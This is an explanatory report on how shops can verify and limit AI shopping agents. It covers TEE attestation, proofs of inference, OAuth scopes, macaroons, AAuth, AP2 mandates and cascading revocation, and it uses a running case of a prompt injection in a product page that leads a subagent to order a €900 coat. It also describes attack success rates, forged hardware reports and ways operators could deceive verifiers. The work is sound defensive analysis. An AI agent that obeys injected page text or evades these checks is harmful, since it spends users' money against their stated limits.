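The test checked the agent that answered a request, but the shop wants to check the agent that sent one. Nguyen and Husain have released a software package that checks the sender, though they did not use it to produce their results. In the package, the sender's own authority writes the approved model, tools and prompt hash into the agent's identity token. The sender's host then signs a report of what is running now, and the receiving organisation compares the report with the token. This would catch an employee who edited the prompt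 without permission, but not an operator that set out to deceive the shop, because the operator supplies both the token and the report.

Finally, the test measured an agent only where the request entered the federation. It did not measure any other agent that later took over the work. For example, Ana's main agent could pass the check and then hand the purchase to a checkout subagent with a different prompt.

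### Letting the hardware measure

Special hardware can do the measuring and signing instead of the operator. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer designed to keep its contents out of reach of the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The hardware hashes the program as it loads, then signs the hash with a key whose certificate leads back to the chip maker or cloud company.

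Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use a TEE to prove that an agent ran behind a particular guardrail, a filter that checks requests and answers:

1. The operator loads a public program f, which contains the guardrail, into the TEE. The TEE records its hash, m.
2. The operator loads its own agent, with its secret prompt, as a private input to f.
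3. When a request x arrives, f runs the agent behind the guardrail and returns a response r.
4. The TEE signs a document that contains m and H(x, r).
5. The user checks the signature, hashes the public code of f to confirm m, and hashes x and r to confirm that the document belongs to this exchange.

They tested this with OpenClaw agents on Amazon's cloud. Verification caught all 10 attempts to alter the guardrail's code, all 100 attempts to alter the document, and all 100 attempts to alter the response. The TEE made the agent 34% slower on average, and the user's check took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or about $140 a month instead of $8. The difference may matter little to Ana's operator, but it would be a lot for Ana if she ran OpenClaw herself. The model, GPT-5.1, ran outside the TEE, so the proof covered how the program called the model but not what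 the model did.

Researchers have also broken the hardware's security. SecurityWeek reports that in October 2025 a team from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that recovers secret keys through a device attached to the computer's memory. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes it as a cheap attack that defeats the latest protections from all three chipmakers. An attacker can use a stolen key to sign false reports. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the team forged a report with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest trust level. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope, and AMD plans no firmware update.

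TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine. An operator that owns its servers has that access, and the operator is the party the shop wants to check. A report is better evidence if the operator rents its servers from a large cloud company, because the operator would then have to get the company's help or break into its data centre to carry out the attack. Even then, the report isn't conclusive, since *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on one generation of AMD processors that needs only software.

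### Binding the certificate to a list of tools

A TEE that measures a program at launch can miss tools that the agent picks up later. Zhou therefore puts a hash of the agent's tool list into its certificate. For n tools, the hash is

H_cert = SHA-256({(name₁, version₁, h₁, permissions₁), …, (nameₙ, versionₙ, hₙ, permissionsₙ)}),

where each h is a hash of that tool's source code. At every request the verifier hashes the current list and refuses access if the result differs from H_cert. Conversations and memories stay outside the hash, so Ana can change her mind about the coat without invalidating the certificate. Hashing ten tools takes about 5 microseconds, and checking the certificates takes about 97.

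For closed-source tools, h covers only a public description, such as the name, version and interface, so the provider can change the code without changing the hash. The verifier also needs an honest account of the current list, but a compromised host could send the old list, just as it could send a false report under ATI.

Every tool update requires a new certificate. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools and weekly updates would need about 520 a year. Each signature takes less than 100 microseconds, so the slow part is having somebody review the changes.

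Zhou would check for a replaced model by rerunning the declared model on recorded requests and comparing the answers. If the substitute gives detectably different answers to a share p of requests, the chance that it passes n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 50 passes, the verifier can be 99% confident that p is below 1 − 0.01^(1/50), or about 9%. This is weak assurance for a shop, because a substitute that misbehaved on one order in a thousand would pass all 50 checks about 95% of the time.

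Models also differ in how closely they repeat their own answers, even on their most predictable setting. Zhou measured what share of characters matched when nine models answered the same prompts again. The average ranged from 17% to 99%, so a changed answer is much stronger evidence of a swapped model for some models than for others.

### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust the operator's machine. It shows that a program produced a certain output without revealing the program's private inputs. In Lin and colleagues' BAID system, the agent's identifier includes a fingerprint of its program and a hash of its configuration. The agent runs in software that generates a proof as it works, and the verifier checks the proof against the fingerprint. A thief who has the agent's key but runs different code can't produce a valid proof.

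On a computer with an Apple M1 chip, proving that the user's face matched the registered owner's took 15 seconds, and proving the configuration took 31. Proving each turn of the agent's work then took 38 to 40 seconds. Proofs for a three-turn purchase would take about 163 seconds, which is longer than Ana's checkout subagent may exist. Checking a proof takes 14 to 93 milliseconds, and the proofs are 238 to 1,236 kilobytes.

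In BAID, the agent calls the model on a remote server. The design proves only that the answer came from that server, not that the model's own computation was correct. Zhou describes BAID as proving the whole model in about 120 seconds, which conflicts with Lin and colleagues' account.

Other systems do prove what the model computed, and they have improved quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older one, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 7 billion parameters. The system in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a 32-billion-parameter model's computation over 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) in 92.5 seconds on one graphics card, at a cost of 6.4 cents.

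That is still 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check. Sable also has to replace the model's usual arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, and the resulting version picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a private model's weights. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg compares with Sable, hides the weights and needs about 19 megabytes per request. A shop might ask for such a proof in a dispute over an expensive order, but probably not for every page view.

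### An operator that keeps its prompt secret

Ana's operator may regard its system prompt as a trade secret. It can send the shop a hash of the prompt instead, so that the shop can check whether the prompt has changed since last week. But a matching hash doesn't show what the prompt contains, which could include an instruction to favour shops that pay a commission.

To learn more, the shop needs someone it trusts to read the prompt and sign the hash. Jin and colleagues' method lets the operator keep the prompt from everyone, but it proves only that the public guardrail ran with it. Zhou's similar method for tools lets an agent prove that it has a valid tool list without naming the tools. It uses BBS+ signatures, which let the holder of a certificate reveal some fields and hide others. Creating and checking the proof each take about 14 milliseconds.

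If the operator puts personal details such as Ana's name and coat size in the system prompt, her agent's hash will differ from every other customer's, and no auditor can approve it in advance. The operator would have to separate these details from the fixed instructions and hash only the instructions. It could then slip an unapproved instruction into the unhashed part.

### A model that changes every day

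If the operator updates its model every day but keeps the name, a check of the name won't detect the updates. A hash of the model's weights would, but the shop would need a new reference value each day. With 50 such operators, it would have to approve 18,250 values a year. An operator that rents its model from another company can't compute this hash, because it doesn't have the weights.

The shop would probably end up accepting each operator's new values automatically. The reference values would then no longer restrict what the operator runs, but they would still leave a record of it. After a wrong order, the shop could look up which version placed it and check other orders from the same version.

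### An approved agent that behaves badly

When the checkout subagent orders the €900 coat, every attestation check can pass because the model, tools and prompt are the approved ones and the hardware is genuine. The harmful instruction was in the product description, and nobody can list all such text in a reference value in advance.

A guardrail might detect the instruction, but guardrails make mistakes. In Jin and colleagues' test, the content filter Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe material. A dishonest operator can also study the public filter to find wording that gets through. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their proof as a proof of safety.

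*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting to behaviour instead. Its system, AEGIS, is designed for high-performance computing clusters and checks whether an agent's observed actions fit the job it has permission to do. It could flag the €900 coat order if the job included the price limit, but a shop that knew the limit could refuse the order without AEGIS.

Attestation is more useful for linking a running agent to earlier tests of the same version. Suppose an auditor tests one version on 300 trial purchases, some of them on malicious pages, and finds no wrong orders. By the formula Zhou uses, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate on such purchases is below 1%. With reliable attestation, the shop knows that this result applies to the agent at its checkout. But the result covers only pages like those in the trial, and an attacker will look for a kind the auditor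 didn't test. Even with an accurate error rate, the shop wouldn't know whether Ana's order is one of the mistakes.

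## Stating and passing on authorisation limits

If the shop knows what Ana allowed, it can limit the cost of her agent's mistakes, even though it can't tell whether a particular order is a mistake. She allowed her agent to buy one winter coat for at most €150 before 18:00. The agent needs to put these limits into a form the shop can check, and they must still apply when it hands the work to its subagents.

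*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* says a platform should be able to verify that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has the permissions it needs for specific actions. The user makes this possible by creating a digital authorisation for one particular agent, much as she might let a calendar application read her appointments. The paper applies this to agents that people run themselves as well as to vendors' agents, because either kind can do harm.

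### What a scope leaves out

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, separate four ideas that people often run together:

- Authority is everything a party may access and do. At the shop, Ana may order anything on sale, read her past orders and change her address.
- A permission is one allowed operation, such as placing an order.
- A grant gives an agent part of the user's authority under stated conditions. Ana's conditions are one coat, €150 and 18:00.
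- An approval is an explicit confirmation of a sensitive step or a wider grant. The agent would need one to buy a coat for €165.

An OAuth scope covers only the permission, so a server that finds orders.write in a token accepts the order at any price. A shop could define narrower scopes, but it would need 240,000 of them to cover every combination of 1,000 price caps, ten quantities and 24 closing hours.

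An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests uses structured data instead. Ana's limit might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "shop_order",
  "category": "coats",
  "max_items": 1,
  "max_total": { "amount": "150.00", "currency": "EUR" },
  "not_after": "2026-12-05T18:00:00Z"
}
```

This states the whole limit, but the shop and the operator must first agree on the field names and what they mean, such as whether max_total includes delivery. Hardt considers this workable within one API but unmanageable across arbitrary services.

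A limit can also get lost between systems. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly. The system then issues a credential that permits sending any mail, so the mail service checks the credential properly and still delivers a message to Bob.

Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a condition on sets. Let P be the approved policy and C the credentials and checks that implement it. The limit survives if

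E(C) ⊆ allowed(P),

where E(C) is everything that C lets the agent do, described in the policy's terms. With orders.write, E(C) includes buying a €900 coat, which is not in allowed(P).

### What MCP's July 2026 revision adds

In the Model Context Protocol specification of 28 July 2026, a tool server has the platform's role in OAuth, and the agent's software is the client.

The revision responds to two kinds of failure, according to *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026). The first is audience confusion, in which a server accepts a token meant for a different server. The second is the confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using its own authority on the attacker's behalf. MCP has required tokens to name their intended server since mid-2025, as *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* notes. A dishonest catalogue server therefore can't use Ana's token at the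 shop's order server.

The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) adds checks on the authorisation server. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, a client must now check the issuer's name when an authorisation response includes one. Under the protocol's list of changes, a client also must not use credentials from one authorisation server at another. The revision deprecates automatic registration in favour of using URLs as client IDs.

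These changes make it harder to misdirect a token, but they don't give the shop any information about Ana's €150 limit. Many servers also lack more basic protection. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) cites a May 2026 study of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, about 41% of which offered tools with no authentication. The study's researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. The study predates the July revision, so it can't show whether the new rules help.

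### Macaroons: limits that a holder can only tighten

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the service that issued it. This suits an agent that creates a subagent that runs for only a few seconds.

The design uses HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short string. Nobody can feasibly compute the string without the key, or recover the key from the string. The shop keeps a secret root key K and gives each new macaroon a random identifier, id. The signatures then form a chain:

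s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ),

where cᵢ is the i-th caveat. Each signature is the key for the next one. For Ana's coat, the chain could run as follows:

```
Shop creates:     s0 = HMAC(K,  id)
Ana's app adds:   s1 = HMAC(s0, "total <= 150 EUR")
                  s2 = HMAC(s1, "items <= 1")
                  s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 18:00")
Her agent adds:   s4 = HMAC(s3, "product = coat-4471")
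```

Each holder passes on the identifier, the list of caveats and only the latest signature. Ana's agent receives s₃, and the checkout subagent receives s₄. When the subagent places an order, the shop recomputes the chain from K with the caveats it received and compares the result with s₄. It then checks that the order satisfies every caveat.

Suppose a malicious page persuades the subagent to buy a different coat for €900. The subagent could try three things:

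- It could delete the product caveat, but it would then have to present s₃. It has only s₄ and can't work backwards.
- It could change 150 to 900. The shop would then compute a different final signature and reject the macaroon.
- It could add "total <= 900 EUR". The signature would be valid, but the shop would still enforce the €150 caveat because all the caveats must hold.

The shop also rejects a caveat it doesn't understand, because it accepts only conditions it has confirmed. This is safer than Sharif's certificates, whose spending limit older software may ignore. The protection fails if the subagent can read its parent's memory and take s₃, so the operator has to prevent that access.

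A caveat can also require another party's consent. Ana's app could add a caveat that an approval service must confirm the order:

1. The app creates a fresh key r. It encrypts r and the condition "Ana has confirmed" for the approval service, and encrypts r again under the macaroon's current signature. Both go into the caveat.
2. The subagent sends the part meant for the approval service to that service, which asks Ana.
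3. If she agrees, the service returns a second macaroon whose root key is r. It can add its own caveats, such as an expiry time one minute later.
4. The subagent ties the two macaroons together with a hash, so that another service can't reuse the confirmation, and sends both to the shop.
5. The shop recomputes the chain, recovers r and checks the second macaroon.

The shop needs no relationship with the approval service. Ana's app has to choose the service and trust it to ask her.

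Macaroons have drawbacks for agents. They are bearer tokens, although Madden (2024) lists a caveat that ties one to the holder's key. Only the shop can verify its macaroons, because verifying them requires K, and anyone with K could forge them. Ana's bank therefore couldn't check the €150 limit, and Ana would need a separate macaroon from every shop her agent might use. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version that avoids this problem. The main reason Madden gives against using macaroons is that they have no standard.

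### Two subagents with €150 each

Attenuation limits each copy of a credential but doesn't cap the total spent across copies. If Ana's agent gives two subagents a €150 macaroon each, they can spend €300 between them. Even one subagent could place several orders, because "items <= 1" applies to each order separately.

The agent could split the budget and give each subagent €75. The total then can't exceed €150, and nobody has to keep a running count. But if the right coat costs €120, neither subagent can buy it, even though Ana's budget covers it. Splitting works better for many small payments, such as search fees.

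A shared counter keeps the whole €150 available to both. It accepts an order of price p only if

spent + reserved + p ≤ 150.

The counter must check an order and reserve its amount in one indivisible step. Suppose the two subagents each try to buy a €140 coat at 14:05. If the counter checks both orders before it records either, both checks find €0 spent, and it allows €280. If it reserves €140 for one order first, it refuses the other, which would bring the total to €280. Wei and Xiong state a theorem that reservations preserve a shared limit if they are indivisible in this way.

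If the subagents all order from one shop, that shop can keep the counter. Every macaroon derived from Ana's original has the same identifier, so the shop can add up all the orders placed under it. If the subagents visit different shops, no shop sees the total. Ana's bank could count across shops because it handles the payments. Her operator could also keep the counter, but the shops would then depend on the operator's honesty.

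Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, puts this kind of record in a gateway between the agents and their tools. The gateway keeps a session for each task and checks every action before it happens. A scope here has four parts: R, the resources an agent may use; A, the types of action it may take; D, the classes of data it may handle; and X, the combinations of actions it may not perform. When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the parent's scope with the scope for the child's role:

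(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The child gets only what both scopes permit, and every prohibition from either scope applies. The gateway also sets ceilings on things such as the number of delegations, irreversible actions and possible damage. A child starts with its parent's consumption already charged against it, so

max(child) − used(child) ≤ max(parent) − used(parent).

Muruaga uses this inequality to prove that the possible damage can't grow from one hop to the next. The proof covers a single chain from parent to child, so to keep two siblings within a shared ceiling, the gateway must also count both against the same session total. Muruaga requires the gateway to check concurrent subagents' action combinations one at a time, because otherwise two subagents could each perform half of a forbidden combination.

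### AAuth: asking the user's own server

In Hardt's AAuth, the user's person server decides what her agents may do. A platform chooses among five modes according to what it needs to know:

| Mode | What the shop learns | Who establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Which agent is calling | The agent's provider |
| Resource-managed | Which person the agent acts for | The shop, through its own login |
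| Person identity | Which person the agent acts for | The person server |
| Person-server authorisation | The person and the scope she agreed to | The person server |
| Federated authorisation | The person and a policy decision | An access server that works for the shop |

A shop can mix the modes, for example by letting any identified agent browse but asking for an authorised scope at the checkout.

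Ana's agent would start by proposing a mission, a plain-language description of what it intends to do. Under person-server authorisation, the purchase would then run as follows:

1. The agent sends its person server the mission "Buy one winter coat for at most €150", with an expiry time of 18:00. Ana approves it, and the server returns the approved text with its SHA-256 hash.
2. The agent obtains a person token for the checkout subagent. This identifies Ana to the shop by a pseudonym and grants no permission.
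3. The subagent presents the person token. The shop replies with a resource token, a signed description of the access the subagent needs.
4. The subagent passes the resource token to the main agent, which sends it to the person server.
5. The person server compares the request with the mission and with what the agent has done so far. It may ask Ana a question. If it agrees, it issues an auth token that works only with the subagent's key.
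6. The subagent signs its order with that key and presents the auth token to the shop.

The shop sees the hash of the mission but not its text. The 18:00 deadline is still a firm limit, because the person server must not issue a token that outlasts the mission. The €150 limit, however, depends on someone's judgment when the agent asks for a token. If the shop requests a general ordering scope and the person server grants it, the token doesn't stop the subagent from ordering a €900 coat.

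Hardt deliberately leaves missions in ordinary language. Scopes and policy engines can determine whether an agent may read certain data, but not whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip, which depends on context that only the person server has. He adds that earlier attempts at universal machine-readable permissions failed because organisations couldn't agree on what the permissions meant.

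This is a good argument for questions of judgment, but a shop can compare €150 directly with a price. If the limit is left in prose, a person or an AI model has to interpret it even though it was already exact. A shop could work around this by issuing a resource token for one basket at one price, which the person server could compare with the mission.

The approved mission also contains a list of tools, but AAuth doesn't enforce it, because no outside party can see which tools an agent uses on its own machine. Hardt calls the auth token the only hard control in the protocol.

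#### Delegation without a visible chain

An AAuth subagent gets its authorisation through its parent, so the parent can refuse or narrow its requests. For workflows that need more than one level of subagents, Hardt uses a chain of independent services, each with its own identity and grant.

The person server judges each step in such a chain, and permissions don't have to shrink from one step to the next. In Hardt's example, a flight-booking service must be able to charge a card through a payment processor, which neither the user nor her agent could do directly. A rule that each step may pass on only part of its own authority would block this ordinary transaction.

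A macaroon lets the shop check for itself that each delegation narrowed the limit. AAuth's tokens leave out the delegation chain, so the shop has to rely on the person server for that check.

The person server in turn depends partly on what the agent tells it, including the agent's reasons for wanting access, which may be false if the agent has been misled. Hardt requires the server to keep the agent's description separate from the shop's, and not to rely on the agent's alone when the shop has described the same operation. He also warns that an agent could widen a mission in small steps until Ana has agreed to something she would have refused at the start. He proposes showing her the original mission and all the accepted changes each time she is asked to approve another.

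### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts spending limits into signed messages. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent is buying, and a linked Payment Mandate, which covers the money. Each has an open stage, before the details are settled, and a closed stage for the purchase. According to FARIGATE, a project that checks these mandates, AP2's developers have contributed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body.

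If Ana won't be present at the checkout, the open mandates contain her constraints, such as a price range and a list of shops the agent may pay. Once the agent has chosen a coat, the closed mandates record the final terms. Whoever checks the mandates compares these terms with her constraints and rejects the €900 coat.

A shop can receive the mandates through the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which agents and shops use to exchange baskets and orders. The shop signs its checkout terms, and the application acting for Ana signs a mandate that contains those terms and the shop's signature. UCP describes the Checkout Mandate as protection for the business and the Payment Mandate as protection for the funds. If Ana later disputes the purchase, both sides have evidence of the terms. Under UCP's August 2026 version, the mandates apply only if both the shop and the application declare support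 for them.

AP2's security document assumes that any agent may act against its user. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) quotes the document's statement that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible", which is why the protocol relies on constraints to limit the damage. The paper found that this protection depends on how developers set the constraints. AP2's sample agent for purchases without the user present fills in a price range and allowed payees. The sample for purchases with the user present leaves the constraints empty, so safety depends on the user noticing a wrong price or seller on the final screen.

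A mandate also can't correct a bad choice that the agent made before anyone signed. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, 2026) analysed version 0.2 and concluded that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent. An attacker can manipulate the messages and tool results that lead to the choice, and the signatures then protect the wrong order from alteration.

### When a misled agent stays within its limits

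An agent that reads a malicious page may misuse a valid credential without exceeding any stated limit. The table applies each design to four things Ana's checkout subagent might do:

| Design | Buys a €900 coat | Buys the wrong coat for €149 | Buys two coats for €140 each | Puts Ana's private data in the delivery note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth scope orders.write | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
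| Macaroon limiting price, items and time | Refused | Allowed, unless a caveat names the right product | Allowed, unless the shop keeps a count | Allowed |
| Bounded Agents gateway | Allowed, unless the order needs approval | Allowed, unless the order needs approval | Refused if the session permits one irreversible action | Refused if the policy forbids reading private data and then contacting outsiders |
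| AAuth with a general ordering scope | Allowed once the subagent has a token | Allowed once the subagent has a token | Allowed once the subagent has a token | Allowed once the subagent has a token |
| AP2 mandates with a price limit | Refused | Allowed if the shop is an approved payee | Depends on whether the checker keeps a total | Allowed |

Muruaga tested the gateway on this problem by inserting the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results don't depend on how easily a model is fooled. Attempts to send data or money to an attacker succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the gateway, depending on the attack, and never with it. The gateway also cut the success rate of attacks that deleted things from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of attacks that altered things, such as calendar entries or scheduled payments, from 90.5% to 12.1%.

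Muruaga's gateway was much less effective against harmful actions that were individually permitted. In a separate set of 510 such attacks, 60.4% still succeeded. The gateway checks the type of action and the resource, but not details such as the price or recipient. It can require approval for a high-impact order, which would give Ana a chance to reject the €900 coat.

The protection against data theft also depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, the success rate of data theft rose from 0% to 39.9% in another test. An attacker can also read the data in one session and send it in the next, because the gateway does not keep its record of past actions when a session ends. The share of legitimate tasks that agents completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated user could approve sensitive actions, and by 13.9 points when the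 gateway refused all such actions.

Narrowing an agent's permissions doesn't stop it from leaking private data in a delivery note it is allowed to send. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of messages can't prevent a leak to a permitted recipient whom outsiders can observe. Such a monitor can't distinguish a note that reads "leave it with the neighbour" from one containing Ana's medical history, so it must allow both or block both. The paper concludes that systems also need to inspect content and control which private data they release.

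The operator can reduce the risk earlier by choosing a plan that needs less authority. To find Ana's coat size, her agent could search her email for old receipts or ask her. If it asks, the checkout subagent has no private messages to leak. Zhou and Zhang recommend comparing plans before granting permissions, since even the minimum permissions for a bad plan can be excessive.

### What to check at the moment of action

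Both November 2026 surveys argue that a valid credential doesn't prove that an action is still allowed. Wei and Xiong would define authority by its effects, such as the money spent or the data disclosed, instead of by the tools an agent may call. None of the 55 systems they compared covers grants, plans, delegation, data flows and changing state together. Their own model does, but they haven't measured it in use.

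For Ana's order, this advice comes down to six checks at the checkout:

1. Work out what the order would do, including the exact product, the total with delivery and the address.
2. Compare those details with Ana's limit, and refuse if the limit contains a condition the shop can't evaluate.
3. Confirm that the grant is still in force. Ana may have changed her mind at 14:00.
4. Find out whether this is a new order or a repeat of one that may already have gone through.
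5. Reserve the money and the single item in one step.
6. If the order goes beyond the limit, get an approval from someone entitled to give it.

An approval should cover one exact order. Muruaga ties each approval to a hash of the action, the target and the details, and lets the agent use the approval only once. If Ana approves a €165 coat, a misled subagent can't use her approval for a €900 one.

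The shop can't do all of this alone, because it doesn't see what influenced the agent. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between information that helps an agent choose within its grant and information that changes the grant. Ana's agent may read the price of a coat from a product page, but a sentence on that page can't raise her limit to €900. The operator has to track where each instruction came from, and the shop should accept a higher limit only with proof that Ana agreed.

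Repeated orders are harder to detect with agents than with ordinary software. A conventional program that gets no reply sends the same request again with the same identifier, so the shop can recognise the repeat. An agent may instead choose another coat or another shop, so the new order looks unrelated to the first. Until someone confirms what happened to the first order, the counter has to keep the €140 for that order reserved, even if Ana's agent then can't buy anything else before 18:00.

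## Cutting off one user, agent or operator

A spending limit caps the damage an agent can do, but a platform may want to stop the agent altogether. Suppose 10,000 people use the same shopping agent as Ana, and one of them, Ben, has his agent try stolen card numbers at the coat shop. The shop can stop Ben by blocking operator.example, but this also stops Ana and everyone else who uses the agent.

To stop only Ben, the shop needs a handle, meaning a value in his requests that singles him out.

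| Whom the shop wants to stop | What it can block | Who else loses access |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | His account at the shop, or a pseudonym that the operator gives him | Anyone who shares his account |
| One hijacked subagent | The subagent's name or key, if it has its own | Nobody, but its parent can start another |
| Someone who stole a signing key | The key's fingerprint | Every agent that signs with that key, until the operator replaces it |
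| A dishonest operator | The operator's URL | All its honest customers |

If the operator signs for everyone with one key, the signature gives the shop only the last two handles.

### Ending a credential

The shop can block any handle on its own servers immediately, but the block has no effect at other shops. Revocation applies more widely because the issuer of a credential ends its validity early, and every platform that learns of this should refuse the credential.

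Certificate authorities publish revocation lists, which are signed files listing certificates that platforms should no longer accept. A platform downloads a new list periodically and may accept a revoked certificate until the next download. It can instead use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to ask the authority about one certificate. The answer is more current, but asking takes time and shows the authority which platform the certificate's holder is visiting.

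Both methods end a whole certificate. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) points out that neither can withdraw a single delegation. To take one task away from an agent, a company would have to end everything the agent does under that certificate.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes how an OAuth client can revoke its own token by telling the authorisation server that it no longer needs it, for instance after the user logs out. This works only if the client cooperates. The platform must also learn of the revocation, because a platform that checks only the token's signature and dates will accept a revoked token until it expires.

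When credentials have short lifetimes, the issuer can cut off a holder without notifying anyone else. It stops renewing the credential, which soon expires. But agents must contact the issuer more often, and an outage at the issuer locks out honest agents as soon as their credentials expire.

Under Web Bot Auth, an operator can revoke a key only by removing it from its published directory. The shop notices when it next fetches the directory. Removing a shared key affects all 10,000 customers, so the operator has to publish a replacement at the same time. The operator could close Ben's account instead, but the signature doesn't identify him, so the shop would have to describe him to the operator by the time and content of his requests.

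### How long a thief keeps access

Suppose a thief copies the operator's signing key. Let D be the time from the theft until the operator removes the key, and C the longest time the shop uses a saved key before it fetches the directory again. The thief can then sign valid requests for up to

D + C.

If the operator takes six hours to notice and the shop refreshes its keys once a day, the exposure lasts at most 30 hours, and 18 hours on average if the removal comes at a random point in the shop's daily cycle. Hourly refreshes would cut the maximum to seven hours. Each shop has its own refresh cycle, so the key may still work at one shop after it has stopped working at another.

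A copied bearer token stops working when it expires, even if nobody notices the theft. A thief who copies a 30-minute token ten minutes after it was issued can use it for another 20 minutes.

A thief who controls the agent's machine can keep renewing the token until someone notices, even if the token requires proof of possession. The last token still works for up to L after that.

| What the thief has | Longest exposure | If detection takes six hours |
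|---|---|---|
| The operator's signing key, and the shop refreshes daily | D + C | 30 hours |
| The operator's signing key, and the shop refreshes hourly | D + C | 7 hours |
| A copy of a 30-minute bearer token, 10 minutes old | L − a | 20 minutes |
| Control of an agent that can renew its 30-minute token | D + L | 6 hours 30 minutes |

In the last case, cutting the token's lifetime from 30 minutes to five saves only 25 minutes. Faster detection would help far more.

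A stolen key can also stay usable for longer if the directory goes down. The Web Bot Auth draft advises sites to keep their saved keys when they can't reach the directory, so a thief who can knock the directory offline can keep using a key that the operator has removed. The shop could refuse any saved copy older than two days, for example, but a long outage would then lock out the operator's honest customers too.

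Agents can do a lot in a short time, so the number of operations may matter more than the number of hours. Liu and colleagues suggest budgeting for

v × (TTL + δ)

operations after a revocation. Here v is the agent's rate of operations, TTL is how long a platform relies on an old answer, and δ is how long the news takes to arrive. With a TTL of 30 minutes and a delay of one minute, an agent that makes five requests a second can make 9,300 more. A person who clicks once every ten seconds would make 186. A lifetime that was short enough for people may therefore be too long for agents.

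A limit on total spending caps the loss however long revocation takes. If Ana's bank counts what her agent spends and blocks any payment that would take the total over €150, a thief can't spend more than that.

Revocation also has to apply to work already under way. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that has a message queued when someone withdraws approval to send it. They add that a delegated agent can keep working after its parent has changed the plan. If the shop accepts Ana's order at 14:29 but doesn't charge her card until 15:00, it needs to check the authorisation again before charging, because she could have cancelled at 14:30.

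### Revoking authority that an agent has passed on

When an agent has delegated part of its task, revoking only its own credential may leave its helpers running. A cascading revocation also revokes the credentials that depend on that one.

Hardt includes a revocation cascade in the September 2026 draft of AAuth. The person server keeps the record of delegation, so it is better able than the shop to trace dependencies. AAuth also allows only one level of subagents, which makes it clear which ones should stop when their parent loses its authority.

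Other systems are more tangled. Suppose Ana authorises a shopping agent and a travel agent. Both delegate payments to the same payment agent, which passes receipts to a bookkeeping agent that another company runs:

```
Ana -> shopping agent -> payment agent -> bookkeeping agent
Ana -> travel agent   -> payment agent
```

The shopping agent now withdraws its delegation to the payment agent. If the cascade cut off every agent further along, the payment and bookkeeping agents would lose access, and Ana's travel agent could no longer pay for her train.

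Under VERA's rule, an agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unrevoked path leads to it from a root, which here is Ana. Let G be the whole graph, e the withdrawn link, and reach(G) everything that can be reached from a root. The agents that should lose access are

T = reach(G) \ reach(G without e),

where the backslash means "except those in". Without the link from the shopping agent, the payment agent is still reachable through the travel agent, so T is empty. If the travel agent withdraws its delegation too, no path remains, and T contains the payment agent and the bookkeeping agent.

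The calculation has to remove all the withdrawn links at once. A program that tested each of the two links separately against the original graph would find an empty T both times and revoke nobody. Liu and colleagues tried this shortcut on 39,991 sets of two to four links in random graphs, and it missed at least one agent in about 21% of them. The error is most likely to matter in an emergency, when a company withdraws many delegations together.

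A cascade can also stop too early. If Ana had no travel agent, both the payment agent and the bookkeeping agent should lose access. But if the cascade covered only her operator's own systems, the bookkeeping agent at the other company would keep its access.

#### How VERA performed

Liu and colleagues tested the rule with LangGraph, a framework for building workflows out of several agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had received authority from more than one parent. They then simulated 1,960 withdrawals of a single link. Revoking everything further along gave the right result in 35.7% of cases, and stopping the cascade at the company's boundary gave the right result in 49.0%.

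VERA was right every time only because the test used VERA's own rule to define the right result. The figures show how far the alternatives depart from that rule, but not whether the rule matches what users want. Liu and colleagues also designed the workloads, so the results are weak evidence of how often companies share agents in practice.

A platform can check a VERA revocation from the proof sent with it, without asking a central server. For each agent that keeps its authority, the proof contains one unrevoked path of signed delegations. For each agent that loses its authority, it contains a signed list of all the delegations that agent had accepted, so the sender can't hide a surviving one. In a graph of 2,000 agents, finding which agents lose their authority took about two milliseconds, and checking the proof took 464 milliseconds. The platform checks the proof once for each revocation,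 not for each request.

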